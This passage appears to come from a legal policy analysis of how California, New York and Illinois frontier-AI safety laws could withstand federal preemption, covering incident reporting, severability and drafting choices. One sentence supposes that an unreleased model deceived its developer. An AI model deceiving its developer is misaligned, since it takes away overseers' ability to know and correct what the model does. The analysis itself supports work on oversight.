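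Once the system was running, the federal duty would be better than SB 53's in several ways. It would cover stolen weights even if no injury followed, and smaller frontier developers would also face penalties. California's attorney general could receive the reports and sue over violations, but only after opting in. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House, states opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Commerce Department, which "may" write those regulations but doesn't have to. If it never wrote them, California would have to persuade a court that it could opt in anyway.

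Suppose Congress kept the federal reporting duty but made it a floor that states could add to. The company would have to report to California by June 22 even if the Commerce Department's system wasn't ready. Once the system was ready, the company could easily obey both laws by reporting to the department within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

If the federal floor saved only state laws that are "more stringent", a company could still argue that California's longer deadline doesn't qualify. California could answer that a second report is an additional duty, but shortening its deadline to 72 hours would be safer.

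SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company that chose to follow the federal rule would satisfy SB 53's reporting requirement, but breaking that rule would then also violate California law. The state's attorney general could sue over a late federal report even if the Justice Department did nothing. California might not receive the report, though, because the designated rule need not require companies to send it to the state. New York's similar provision requires the company to send the state a copy at the same time.

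### Drafting choices that could help

New York's copy requirement is easy to add and would be useful under any floor. Illinois went further than either state by letting a company satisfy the state's whole act through a federal rule, provided that rule also requires equivalent outside audits. This reduces duplication but leaves the state little to do except check whether the federal rule is still good enough.

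A legislature can also separate duties that apply before release from those that apply afterward. SB 53 requires a single framework document covering testing, security, release and internal use, so a court applying a federal ban on state regulation of AI development might find it hard to uphold only part of that requirement. Requiring two shorter documents would make this easier. California put SB 53's whistleblower protections in the Labor Code, while most of the law is in the Business and Professions Code. That placement supports the argument that the protections regulate employment.

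A state could put its chatbot rules for minors in a separate law. The FRONTIER Act exempts laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors", and a company could argue that a law written for every user doesn't qualify, even if most of its provisions help children. Zoning rules should limit a data center's noise or water use regardless of what its computers do, because a town that banned only buildings used to train large models would be regulating AI development.

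States sometimes copy each other's laws partly to protect them from federal preemption. Before New York acted, MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in New York and California could better withstand it. By July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as "essentially" a national framework. Matching laws weaken the complaint that state rules form a patchwork, and that may influence Congress. They don't help in court once Congress has acted, because a statute that preempts state incident reporting laws does so whether or not those laws match.

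States can also rely on laws they already have. If a developer published a safety framework and secretly ignored it, an attorney general might be able to sue under the state's general ban on deceptive business practices. Such a ban has a good chance of surviving under all four scenarios, but it can't make a company publish a framework.

### Do laws written to survive still protect anyone?

A state that writes its law to fit every possible exemption may end up with one that does little for safety. The frontier laws are already much weaker than their first versions. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before release. SB 53 requires neither, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside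 audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The limits are now $1 million and $3 million.

The threat of preemption was probably not the main reason states rejected or weakened AI safety bills. Newsom's veto reflected fears about California's competitiveness. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders then strengthened the version she proposed. Illinois's governor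 signed the first state law requiring audits a month after the House draft proposed to preempt it. Colorado is a better example of preemption's influence, since its legislature cut back its law after months of federal pressure, though state legislators had already tried to amend it in 2025.

The objection is more persuasive about which subjects survive. Chatbot rules protect people from real harm, but they can't replace rules about catastrophic risk. A state that passed only the laws in the table most likely to survive could require a chatbot to remind teenagers to take a break, but it might never learn that an unreleased model had deceived its developer.

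A weaker law isn't always safer from preemption. The FRONTIER Act's list covers the main contents of the moderate laws that states have passed, but it doesn't cover a duty to build a shutdown mechanism or a ban on releasing a model that fails a safety test. Parts of a stricter law like SB 1047 might therefore survive even though SB 53 would not.

Developers would have a serious conflict preemption argument against such a law. The act would let the Commerce Department halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have auditors weigh the largest developers' risks against their models' benefits. A state ban on release could upset that balance. The state could answer that the act makes the department's emergency orders the exclusive means for *federal* officials to stop a model on that ground, and does not address what states may do. A court could reasonably accept either argument.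 Under a development ban, the shutdown and testing rules would almost certainly be preempted.

A legislature can make a strong law more durable by putting a testing requirement and an incident-reporting requirement in separate sections and providing that each stands if the other is struck down. If a court struck down the testing requirement, the state would have lost time and legal fees, but it would still receive the reports unless federal law preempted those too.
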